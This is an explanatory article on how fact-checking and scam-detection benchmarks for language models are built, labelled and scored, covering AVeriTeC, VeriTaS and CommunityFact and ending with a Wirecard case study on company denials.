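# How language models are tested on fact-checking and scam detection, and what the scores mean

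## What is a model asked to do in these tests, and how is it scored?

Fact-checking and scam-detection benchmarks are sets of test items for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. Each item is either a claim to check against evidence or a message that may be fraudulent. The model gives a verdict on each item, such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence" for a claim, or "scam" for a message. A program then compares each verdict with the gold label, which is the verdict the benchmark's makers count as correct, and adds up the results. People assign the gold labels, sometimes with the help of software, and the labels can be wrong.

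Both tasks are now ordinary uses of chatbots. About half of US adults (49%) used one in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, and a third of those users ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. On the social network X, people tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. (The abstract of *@Grok Is This True?*, a preprint on the same requests, has a somewhat higher count of 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.)

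OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month". This figure comes from the company that sells ChatGPT and counts only uses. The report does not give how often ChatGPT called a scam safe. Advice columnists recommend the practice anyway. For example, Colburn (2026), in *Do artificial intelligence detection apps really work on scam messages?*, suggests it as a first use for people who have never tried a chatbot.

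*Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. Vlachos and Riedel started with 221 statements already rated by journalists at Channel 4 and PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. They kept 106, dropping predictions, claims about causes, statements that did not concern facts, and anything whose sources were not online. A hundred claims are too few to train a classifier. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) supplied 12,836 from PolitiFact, in a dataset known as LIAR. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) added 185,445 claims that paid annotators had written by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Scam detection developed separately, from spam filtering. Researchers had been training classifiers on emails labelled as wanted or unwanted since the late 1990s, and they later used collections of phishing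 emails and fake login pages.

### Judging a claim

Most current benchmarks use some version of FEVER's three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information (NEI), which means that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. NEI is itself a verdict, and a model can get it right or wrong. Thorne and colleagues gave their annotators the example "Shakira is Canadian". If the only evidence is a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, the correct label is NEI rather than refuted, because people can hold two citizenships. "Supported" and "refuted" describe how a claim relates to some evidence, not whether the claim is true. Supported claims are usually true and refuted claims usually false, but this can fail when the evidence is thin or mistaken.

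Journalists tend to use finer scales. PolitiFact has six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire", the last for statements that are inaccurate and also ridiculous. A mostly true statement is accurate but needs clarification. A half-true one is partially accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, and a mostly false one contains an element of truth but ignores facts that would give a different impression. (LIAR has "barely true" in place of "mostly false", which is what PolitiFact used to call the same rating.)

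Suppose a model is tested on the invented claim "The town of Marlow Bay halved its library budget in 2025." It receives the claim, an extract from the town's accounts showing £4.0 million for 2024 and £3.1 million for 2025, and instructions that list the allowed verdicts. The instructions printed in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) are typical. They define each verdict in a line, tell the model to work out what the evidence shows and whether it addresses the claim, and ask for some reasoning followed by one verdict from the list. If the model reasons that the cut was a bit under a quarter and ends with "Refutes", the scoring program discards the reasoning, compares the last word with the gold label, "refuted", and marks the answer correct. If the extract had shown only the 2025 figure, the gold label would have been "not enough information"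 (NEI), and the same answer would have been marked wrong.

On PolitiFact's scale the Marlow Bay claim would probably rate "mostly false", since there was a cut. Researchers often reduce such scales to two labels, and where they divide the scale determines which answers count as errors. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) mapped the ratings of many fact-checking organisations onto five categories and then onto two, counting both "partly false/misleading" and half-true claims as "false". A model that answered "true" to a half-true claim was therefore marked wrong, and it had no intermediate verdict to choose.

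### Judging a message

The scam task normally has two labels, scam and legitimate. An invented example is the text message "Your parcel is at our depot. Pay the £1.45 redelivery fee within 24 hours to avoid return", followed by a link to an address that no courier owns. The model receives the text, perhaps with the sender's number, and an instruction to choose one of the two labels. If it answers "scam", which is also the gold label, the program records a hit. A real courier might send an almost identical message because customs duty is due on a real parcel. This is a hard benign case, a legitimate message with features typical of scams, and if the model answers "scam", the program records a false alarm. A model that is too quick to answer "scam" will score well on a test set without such cases.

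Some tests use a whole conversation instead of a single message because a scam can develop over several messages. OpenAI says the scams it has disrupted usually begin with cold outreach, then try to create enthusiasm or panic, and then extract money or information. The opening message of a fake job offer may therefore contain nothing fraudulent. Test designers have to decide whether the model gives one verdict at the end or a verdict after every message. If it gives a verdict after every message, they also have to decide whether a correct one still counts when it comes after the victim has paid.

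### Retrieving evidence, then giving a verdict

The Marlow Bay example left out the hard part, finding the accounts. Vlachos and Riedel proposed four stages modelled on what journalists do: pick out the statement to check, turn it into questions, find the answers in suitable sources, and reach a verdict from the answers. In the shorter version that became standard, a system searches a collection for the documents most relevant to the claim, then reads them with the claim and chooses a label.

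The system that Thorne and colleagues built to accompany FEVER first ranked Wikipedia pages by the words they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight. It then ranked the sentences on those pages in the same way. Finally, it used a classifier trained to tell whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Language models have largely replaced that classifier, and in newer "agentic" systems the model also helps control the search. Usmanova and colleagues tested such a system using Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, which could either give a verdict or request another search. It requested another search for 16 of 63 claims.

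A wrong verdict from a pipeline can mean bad retrieval or bad judgment, and the final score does not tell them apart. For that reason it matters what the model could consult, its evidence condition. There are four main ones:

- Nothing. The model gets the claim alone and relies on what it learned in training. Researchers call this closed-book.
- A supplied passage. Often this is "gold evidence", the very sentences that the annotators used to decide the label, so that retrieval cannot fail.
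- A set of pages. A retrieval step picks from a fixed collection, such as the opening sections of Wikipedia articles in FEVER.
- Live web search. This comes closest to a chatbot in daily use, but results change from day to day, and a search may turn up a published fact-check that already states the answer (verdict leakage).

The test condition can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. When Usmanova and colleagues changed the evidence but kept the prompt identical, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on those same 63 claims ranged from 38% to 87%. A closed-book score differs from a claim-only baseline, although both use only the claim as input. The baseline is a simple classifier with no knowledge of the world, trained on other claims in the same benchmark. If it does well, the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims.

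### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Accuracy is less informative when one label is more common than the others. If 80 of 100 claims are false and 20 are true, a model that answers "false" every time is 80% accurate without checking any of them.

The other measures look at one label at a time. Take "false" as the label to detect:

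- Precision is the share of claims the model called false that really are false, here 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of the false claims that the model caught, here 80 of 80, or 1.00.
- The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that the model wrongly flagged, here 20 of 20, or 100%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. For "false", F1 is 0.89. The model never used the label "true", so recall for that label is zero and F1 is zero by convention. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Here it is (0.89 + 0) / 2, or about 0.44.

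By contrast, a second invented model bases its answers on the claims, and correctly labels 60 of the 80 false ones and 16 of the 20 true ones.

| | Always answers "false" | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Precision for "false" | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Recall for "false" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| F1 for "false" | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| F1 for "true" | 0 | 0.57 |
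| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The second model is less accurate but more useful. Gaps like this occur in real results. Usmanova and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, with retrieved evidence on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims with a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. It reached 71% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 was 0.82 for refuted claims, 0.71 for supported ones, 0.20 for NEI and zero for conflicting evidence.

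The scores are calculated the same way for messages, with "scam" as the label to detect. Recall is the share of scams the model catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags. Precision depends on both of these and on the base rate, the share of all messages that are scams, which the test's makers choose.

Some benchmarks add conditions to what counts as correct. In FEVER, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict earns credit only if the system also returns the right evidence sentences. The 2018 system scored 31.87% under this rule and 50.91% without it. A program that always answered "not enough info" (NEI) would have scored 33.3% under the same rule, because a third of the test set has that label and NEI answers need no evidence.

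Scores are harder to interpret when models can decline to answer. Saju and colleagues let the models reply "no verdict", which (unlike NEI in FEVER) matched no gold label. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranked first with 73% accuracy but gave no verdict on 43% of the 61,514 claims, so the 73% can only cover the claims it answered. It gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all claims. If the other models' accuracy was calculated the same way, the older GPT-3.5 was correct on about 58% of all claims and the small Llama 3.1 8B on about 57%, which would put both above GPT-4o. Both ways of counting are valid, and someone who can pass unanswered claims to a human may well prefer GPT-4o.

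If a model also gives a confidence level with each verdict, researchers can measure its calibration, which is how closely those levels match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence.

### Agreement between the people who label

All of these scores take the gold label as given. One check on the labels themselves is annotator agreement: have two people label the same items separately and see how often they match. Raw agreement has the same flaw as accuracy, since two people who both say "false" most of the time will often match by luck. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims like this:

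| | B says false | B says true |
|---|---|---|
| A says false | 70 | 10 |
| A says true | 10 | 10 |

Two annotators agree on 80 of 100 claims. Each labels 80% of the claims false, so labelling at random at those rates would produce 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If they had agreed on 40 false and 40 true claims, with the same 20 disagreements split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

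Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, its value is nearly the same as kappa's. Its advantages are that it works with missing labels and any number of annotators, and that it can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. This helps on a six-point scale, where "false" against "mostly false" is a much smaller disagreement than "false" against "true".

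A single kappa can also hide large differences in agreement between categories. When two people working with Wack and Warren sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, they agreed on 84% (kappa 0.76). They agreed on 99% of the 72 replies that both had called either true or false, and nearly all their disagreements were about what counts as "mixed".

Kappas from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the annotators may have had different tasks. Wang reports 0.82 for LIAR, where annotators read PolitiFact's finished analyses and checked whether they agreed with the ruling. Thorne and colleagues report 0.68 for FEVER, where five annotators each had to find the evidence and choose a label without seeing anyone else's reasoning.

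## Where do the claims come from, and who decides which are false?

Most benchmark makers collect claims that someone else has already judged, or pay people to write claims that are known to be true or false. Few investigate claims themselves. Most benchmarks draw on one of four sources: fact-checkers' archives, crowd-written notes on X, recent news, or annotators.

The archives hold the most real-world claims. Many fact-checking organisations attach a ClaimReview record to each article, a standard block of data that gives search engines the claim, the rating and a link. Journalists choose what to check, and they mostly choose claims that are spreading and look false, though how strongly they favour such claims varies a lot. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) collected French and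 German records and used a lookup table to convert each organisation's ratings into common labels. By its figures, about 9% of the 5,170 French claims and 3% of the 3,555 German ones were rated true. The French desk of the news agency AFP supplied two fifths of the French claims and rated fewer than 1 in 200 of them true, while the broadcaster TF1 rated a quarter of its claims true. This is probably because TF1's journalists also publish checks that confirm a claim and AFP's seldom do.

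Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write under posts on X. A note becomes public only after enough contributors with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful, so a note that only one political camp likes stays hidden. Public notes therefore tend to correct errors that people on different sides can agree about. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) chose this source for *CommunityFact* because they think that news outlets, encyclopedias and professional fact-checkers miss many local and social-media stories. The same objection applies to benchmarks such as LiveFact (2026), which take claims from recent web and news text and so depend on what the outlets covered.

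Some datasets use synthetic claims, which annotators write themselves. For FEVER, they did this by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, compared 18 earlier datasets and judged that the claims could be understood without further context in all six synthetic datasets, but in none of the 12 with real-world claims. The drawback of synthetic claims is that a "refuted" one is usually something nobody ever believed or spread, made by changing a detail in a true sentence.

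### AVeriTeC: annotators retrace a journalist's work

Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted real claims with the tidiness of written ones. They started with 8,000 English fact-checking articles from 2020 and 2021, taking every claim that fact-checkers had rated true and a random selection of the others. After removing duplicates and articles they could not open, they had annotators from a contractor work through the rest in rounds:

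1. One annotator picks out the article's main claims and adds the context that a stranger would need. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, needs a country and a date. Predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images go out.
2. Another annotator breaks the journalist's reasoning into questions and answers them from web pages published before the claim. The fact-checking article itself does not count as a source. This annotator also gives a provisional verdict, which may differ from the journalist's.
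3. A new annotator, who has not seen the article, reads only the claim, the questions and the answers, then gives a verdict and a short justification.
4. If the two verdicts differ, fresh annotators write new questions and answers and judge them again. If they still differ, the claim goes out.

About a quarter of the claims needed the repeat. The result was 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, each labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" (NEI) or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out.

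To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had other annotators redo 100 claims and reported a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes annotators would agree by chance one time in four, because there are four labels, and ignores how common each label is. A kappa of 0.619 therefore means that about 29 of the 100 claims got a different verdict the second time, although all of them had passed a check in which two annotators had to agree. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most claims being refuted, was 0.503.

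The AVeriTeC score combines evidence and verdict. In FEVER, a program can check whether a system returned the right Wikipedia sentence. On the open web the same fact may appear on many pages, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues compare wording instead. The system submits up to ten question-and-answer pairs. A program measures how much each one overlaps with each of the annotators' pairs, using METEOR, a measure from 0 to 1 that came from research on machine translation. It then matches the pairs one to one so that the total overlap is as high as possible:

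evidence score = (highest total overlap of matched pairs) / (number of annotators' pairs)

If the evidence score is below 0.25, the verdict earns nothing, even if it is correct.

In an invented example, the claim is that Marlow Bay halved its library budget, and the annotators wrote one question-and-answer pair about the 2024 budget and one about the 2025 budget. A system that asks similar questions might get overlaps of 0.5 and 0.3. Its evidence score is (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4, so its verdict counts. Another system asks only "By how much did the town cut the budget?" and answers "22.5%". If that overlaps with one of the annotators' pairs by 0.3, the evidence score is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, and the system gets no credit for its verdict even though it is correct.

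People would often fail this test too. For the 100 claims that were annotated twice, the average evidence score of one set of annotations against the other was 0.22, below the pass mark. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa and another looked up how many litres of alcohol it consumes per head. Both approaches are reasonable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend human evaluation as more reliable.

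The 2023 results are out of date, but they show the effect of the rule. A pipeline built from small open models scored 0.15, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without web access scored 0.10. ChatGPT's verdicts alone were better (macro-F1 of 0.39 against 0.23), but it scored lower because its evidence often did not match the annotators' and was sometimes made up.

Later papers often report only verdict accuracy, which is a different and easier measure. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on AVeriTeC's development set. The best system, which used the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, got 75.2% of verdicts right. GPT-4o, also from 2024, got 53.2% right with no evidence. In that set, 61% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would beat GPT-4o's score.

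### VeriTaS: seven automated stages

AVeriTeC's last claims date from December 2021, so a current model may have read the fact-checks in training. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, try to stay ahead of this by adding new claims every quarter. That would be slow and expensive with human annotators, so they automated the construction:

1. A program collects ClaimReview records, about 398,000 of them from January 2016 to March 2026.
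2. It keeps those whose publishers belong to one of two professional fact-checking networks, about 335,000.
3. It downloads the full articles.
4. It looks for the post or page where the claim first appeared. More than half of the records that reached this stage had none that could be retrieved, and the program discarded them.
5. GPT-5.2 or a Gemini model rewrites each claim as a self-contained statement, with the image or video attached where the claim concerns one.
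6. Four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a Gemini model) read the fact-checking article and rate the claim.
7. GPT-5.2 or a Gemini model rewrites false claims into true ones.

Ratings such as "half true" or "three Pinocchios" combine several questions, so in stage 6 the models answer four separate ones. They judge whether any image or video is genuine, whether the claim presents it in its correct context, whether the text is true, and whether it leaves out something crucial. Each answer is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means not enough information (NEI), and the program averages the four models' numbers. The claim's overall rating, which Rothermel and colleagues call its integrity, is the lowest of the last three answers. It excludes the first because a claim may correctly describe a fake image as fake. A claim rated above 1/3 is "intact" and one rated below −1/3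 is "compromised". If the models' numbers differ by more than 1, the program drops the claim.

Stage 7 exists because only about 0.3% of the records yield an intact claim. The models produced about 32,000 corrected versions, and the program discarded around a third, mostly because they were too dull or specific for anyone to share or because the four raters disagreed about them. The finished set has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter since the start of 2020. Half of the claims are intact, and nearly all of those are corrected versions.

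To validate the ratings, Rothermel and colleagues had at least two people rate each of 204 claims on the same scales. The people and the models chose the same category (compromised, uncertain or intact) for 97.5% of the claims, with a mean squared error of 0.034 on the full scale. This is close agreement, but both the people and the models had read the fact-checking article first, so it confirms only that the models understood the journalists' conclusions. If a journalist was wrong, both would be wrong. Rothermel and colleagues also dropped some ratings on which people differed by more than 1, which removed some of the difficult cases.

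Mean squared error is also the benchmark's main score. If a claim's rating is 1, a model that answers 1/3 has an error of (2/3)² = 0.44, one that answers 0 has an error of 1, and one that answers −1 has an error of 4. A confident mistake therefore costs four times as much as an admission of ignorance. Rothermel and colleagues consider an average of 0.1 acceptable, and none of the models they tested on the first quarter of 2026 achieved it. These four are from 2025 and early 2026:

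| Model | Error with web search | Error without search | Without search, intact claims | Without search, compromised claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.64 |

Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to call every claim false. It is therefore almost perfect on false claims, but on true ones it does worse than a noncommittal answer would. On a test set with nine false claims for every true one, roughly the ratio in an archive, its average error would be about 0.17 and it would look excellent. This is a good reason to balance true and false claims in the set, even if that means using manufactured claims.

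The ranking here also depends on the metric. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 on plain three-way accuracy without search, 81% to 62%, but Opus has the lower squared error because it gives more hedged answers.

Rothermel and colleagues also ran the models without search on 100 claims from each quarter since 2020. All of them did worse on claims that appeared after their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Errors rose on text-only claims too, so the growing share of claims with video, which are harder, does not fully explain the increase.

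### CommunityFact: from a note to a pair of claims

Singh and colleagues took notes written in 2025 that still had "helpful" status in March 2026, a delay that gives ratings time to settle. They removed notes about images and video, kept the five most common languages (English, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and French), and had GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, pick out those on politics and finance. GPT-5.5 then read each of the remaining 11,545 posts with its note and wrote short standalone claims. It labelled a claim false if the post made it and the note refuted it, and true if the note stated or supported it.

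One example in GPT-5.5's instructions is a post claiming that the bank JPMorgan had filed a form on 27 December 2025 disclosing $4.875 billion in silver losses. The note said that no such filing existed, and that the latest one, from 8 December, was about a board member's resignation. From the post and note, the model should extract a false claim, that JPMorgan filed the form on 27 December, and a true one, that the 8 December filing did not mention silver. GPT-5.5 then checks its own output. The published set has 15,992 claims, of which 9,970 are true.

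Singh and colleagues checked 361 of these themselves. They found every label consistent with the note, and 90.3% consistent with their own judgement of whether the claim was true. That judgement was not fully independent, since they could see the note and the label when they made it, which may have biased them towards agreeing with the label.

Singh and colleagues describe three causes for the other 9.7%:

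- In rewriting, GPT-5.5 sometimes changed the claim, for instance from "the highest" to "among the highest".
- Some claims depend on a contested legal or historical framing, such as the status of Kashmir, and the note's author and the auditor framed it differently.
- Some notes discuss the background to a claim without settling the claim itself.

If one label in ten is doubtful, a model with perfect judgement would score only about 90%. The best result comes fairly near that. Singh and colleagues held back the 3,578 most recent claims for testing and report macro-F1 out of 100:

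| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |

Seven open models without search all scored 70 or lower. Reasoning raised the scores of two models in the table and slightly lowered Gemini's, while search raised all three. When Singh and colleagues also supplied the links from the original note, Grok 4.3's score rose another two points and Gemini's did not improve.

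### True claims are scarce, so someone has to supply them

The share of true claims in a dataset mostly reflects a decision by its makers:

| Dataset | True | False | Other | Where the true claims come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeCovid | 1% | 95% | 4% | fact-checkers |
| AVeriTeC (test set) | 26% | 62% | 13% | fact-checkers, with every "true" rating included |
| VeriTaS | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | models' corrections of false claims |
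| FEVER | 55% | 20% | 25% | annotators, from Wikipedia |
| CommunityFact | 62% | 38% | none | mostly Community Notes |
| CoAID | 93% | 7% | none | sources that its makers considered reliable |

The figures for FakeCovid, FEVER and CoAID come from *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 datasets that examined 36 collections of claims in detail. It warns mainly about datasets whose true and false items come from different sources, because a model can learn to recognise the source.

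Thibault and colleagues looked for such clues by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. On IFND, a set of Indian news claims, it reached a macro-F1 of 82%, where guessing would give 50%. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all the tweets that mentioned politicians were labeled "false". On Twitter16, a classifier given only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on when the tweet was posted, reached an F1 of 96.5%. Few people would now use Twitter16 to test a chatbot, and a chatbot not trained on a set cannot learn its quirks in the same way. Those sets are old, but the newer ones have the same structure.

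Models worded all the claims in VeriTaS, but most of the false ones restate something that people had posted or said, while nearly all the true ones are models' corrections. Rothermel and colleagues checked whether this difference helps the models they test. GPT-5.2, which had written many of the corrections, did better on 300 of them than on the 147 intact claims that came straight from fact-checkers when measured by squared error (0.46 against 0.58), but worse when measured by three-way accuracy (66% against 71%). Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both sets. These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't cover a model trained on the benchmark, which Rothermel and colleagues admit might find a shortcut.

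CommunityFact has a similar split, since its false claims come from posts and many of its true ones from corrections. "The 8 December filing did not mention silver" sounds like a correction, which may hint that it is true. GPT-5.5 was told to give true and false claims the same level of detail, which deals with differences in length but not in tone or subject. A baseline model trained only on the text of the set's 12,414 training claims would measure how well the wording predicts whether a claim is true. Singh and colleagues tested ten language models, none of them trained on the set, so their scores do not measure this.

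The selection of claims can also make the labels correlate with political lean. Thibault and colleagues used language models to estimate the lean of claims in their collection, and the models rated 19% of false claims as leaning Republican and 9% as leaning Democratic, compared with 10% and 12% of true claims. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from what politicians said and how much from which claims fact-checkers chose to examine, but a model that learned the association would score higher either way.

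### Rewriting can change what is being checked

A claim taken from a post or an article usually needs some rewriting before anyone can judge it alone. If the rewriter adds too little context, the original label may no longer fit. Thibault and colleagues found an example in LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact claims. PolitiFact had called a statement false because it was part of a fake video, but the extracted text did not mention the video and was true on its own. A model that labeled it true would be marked wrong. They then looked at 100 LIAR-New claims on which GPT-4 (a version from early 2024) with web search had disagreed with the gold label. In 55 of them, two annotators agreed that the model's reasoning was valid.

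Adding or changing too much causes the opposite problem. A small edit, such as "among the highest" in CommunityFact, can make a false claim true while its label stays the same.

The three benchmarks guard against this in different ways. AVeriTeC's second verdict comes from someone who sees only the rewritten claim and the evidence, which should expose a claim that no longer fits its label. Its agreement figure doesn't test the rewriting, because the annotators who redid the 100 claims started from the rewritten versions. Rothermel and colleagues had different models redo 689 claims from late 2025 and found that the wording changed only slightly and the ratings hardly changed (a squared error of 0.007). The choice of rewriting model therefore seems to matter little, though two models can both drop the same detail. Singh and colleagues rely mainly on GPT-5.5's audit of its own work, plus the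 human check of 361 claims.

### Models on both sides of the test

GPT-5.5 wrote and labelled all of CommunityFact, but Singh and colleagues did not test that model. For VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on claims from early 2026 that the same three models had helped to rate. The results give little sign that this raised their scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which did no labelling, came first, although another Claude model was one of the raters. Llama 4 Maverick did worse than any other general-purpose model with search.

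Llama 4 Maverick's results also suggest why models can be trusted to label claims that they cannot check. Working alone as a labeller, it matched the human raters more closely than any of the other three models did, with a squared error of 0.042. When it fact-checked different claims using web search, its error was about twenty times as high. As a labeller, it is given the fact-checking article and only has to report what the journalist concluded. Every rater's dependence on the same article is therefore a bigger risk in model-written labels than a weak model guessing.

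### Misinformation written by models

The claims in these archives mostly come from posts and speeches by people. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied misleading articles written by language models. The researchers asked seven models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 5,880 such articles on 60 topics from recent news. Half were to be invented and half were to distort real articles, though the models refused or failed in some cases. GPT-5.2 then rated how checkable, harmful and credible each article appeared, and how much work it would take to check. It did this without looking anything up, so the ratings do not measure whether a model can tell that an article is false.

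The invented articles typically combined real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with experts who do not exist, so a reader who looks up the institution will find it. The distorted articles are hard to detect by checking individual claims. When Huang and colleagues had a checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, do this, it found support for about 80% of the claims in the subtlest distortions, compared with about 96% in the originals. Someone who checked three or four sentences could easily find nothing wrong, and a benchmark of single claims does not test whether a model can detect such an article.

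Checking an article also cost far more than generating it, about 18 US cents on average compared with 1.5. Checking cost less than 4 times as much as generating for the most expensive writing model, and 169 times as much for the cheapest. These are estimates based on the prices of one agent and one search service. Some articles contained claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or unpublished data.

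Claims that nobody can settle are rare in the benchmarks, because a claim normally enters an archive after someone has reached a conclusion about it. AVeriTeC labels 6% of its test claims "not enough evidence". VeriTaS rates 94 of its 25,000 claims as uncertain, and CommunityFact has no label for unsettled claims. A model could do well on all three and still give confident verdicts on claims it should leave open.

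## Why are claims about companies and markets hard to label?

Claims about companies often can't be settled yet, or mean different things to different people who repeat them. Some are easier to label because a document can settle them, such as "The retailer recalled this kettle in May", "the company reported a loss of £12 million", and the claim in CommunityFact about JPMorgan's filing. But a claim that the company "made a loss" can need a different label from one that it "reported a loss", because the first is about its money and the second is about what it published.

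Rumours are harder to label. Suppose people on a forum say that a rival is about to buy a supermarket chain, and the chain's shares rise by 8%. Anyone can check that the rumour exists and that the price moved, but whether a sale is coming depends on private talks. The price rise is weak evidence of a sale, because a false rumour would have had the same effect if enough people believed it. Some rumours are also predictions. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the restaurant chain Olive Garden would close in 2020. AVeriTeC's rules would have excluded it as a prediction while it was spreading, but by 2021 it was an ordinary claim that anyone could check.

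### What "scam" means in an accusation

One example is the accusation "Brackwell Kitchens is a scam", about an invented firm. Forty customers have paid deposits and received no kitchen or refund, and the firm blames a bankrupt supplier. The police are investigating but have charged nobody, and the regulator has published no warning. Reviewers complain that nobody answers the phone.

| What "scam" means | Label on these facts |
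|---|---|
| A court has convicted the firm of fraud | refuted |
| The firm took deposits for kitchens it never meant to deliver | not enough information (NEI) |
| A regulator has warned the public about the firm | refuted, until a warning appears |
| Customers paid and got nothing | supported |
| The service is poor | no label, since this is an opinion |

Most people who make the accusation probably mean that the firm never intended to deliver, which is the hardest version to label because it depends on intent. The "refuted" labels are correct for the narrow legal meanings, but somebody about to pay a deposit would take "refuted" to mean that the firm is honest. A benchmark maker can avoid this misreading by rewriting the accusation as one of the five statements, but the benchmark then tests a more precise claim than the one people make.

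### Wirecard and the company's own word

A company's own website is usually the best source available for a recall or a price, because the company has the records and little reason to misstate them. It may have equally good records of its own misconduct, but it has a strong reason to deny the misconduct. A labeller who ranks sources by how official they look will give that denial the same weight as a recall notice or a listed price.

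Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's main share index, in September 2018. At the end of January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing a whistleblower, that a senior executive in Asia had used forged and backdated contracts to create suspicious transactions. *Wirecard shares tumble amid fraud accusations*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, quotes the company calling the story "false, inaccurate, misleading and defamatory". Police in Singapore raided Wirecard's offices there. A few days later prosecutors in Munich said they had found no evidence of the alleged wrongdoing, according to DW.

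Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, then banned investors for two months from opening or enlarging short positions in Wirecard, which are bets that its shares will fall. It issued the ban on 18 February in its *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019). The shares had dropped from €167 to €99 in just over two weeks, and BaFin pointed to earlier "short attacks" on the company, aided by negative reporting. BaFin was concerned about market confidence and took no view in the order on whether the accounts were right, but a labeller in a hurry could easily conclude that it had sided with the company. By April, German authorities were investigating the newspaper's reports, according to Reuters' *German market regulator lifts short sale ban on Wirecard* (2019).

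Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, said that there had been no material findings about the accounting of any subsidiary. According to GRIP's *‘Baron Münchhausen’?*, Rajah & Tann, the law firm in charge of the investigation, objected in a letter to him on 13 February 2019 that the public might wrongly think the firm had found the allegations baseless. Anyone labelling from Braun's statement alone would have missed this objection. In October, after another *Financial Times* article, Wirecard's *Statement on Financial Times article* (2019) called the allegations "already fully refuted". Avanza, a Swedish stockbroker, carried the statement on its website, so a search tool could have found the denial on a page that looked independent.

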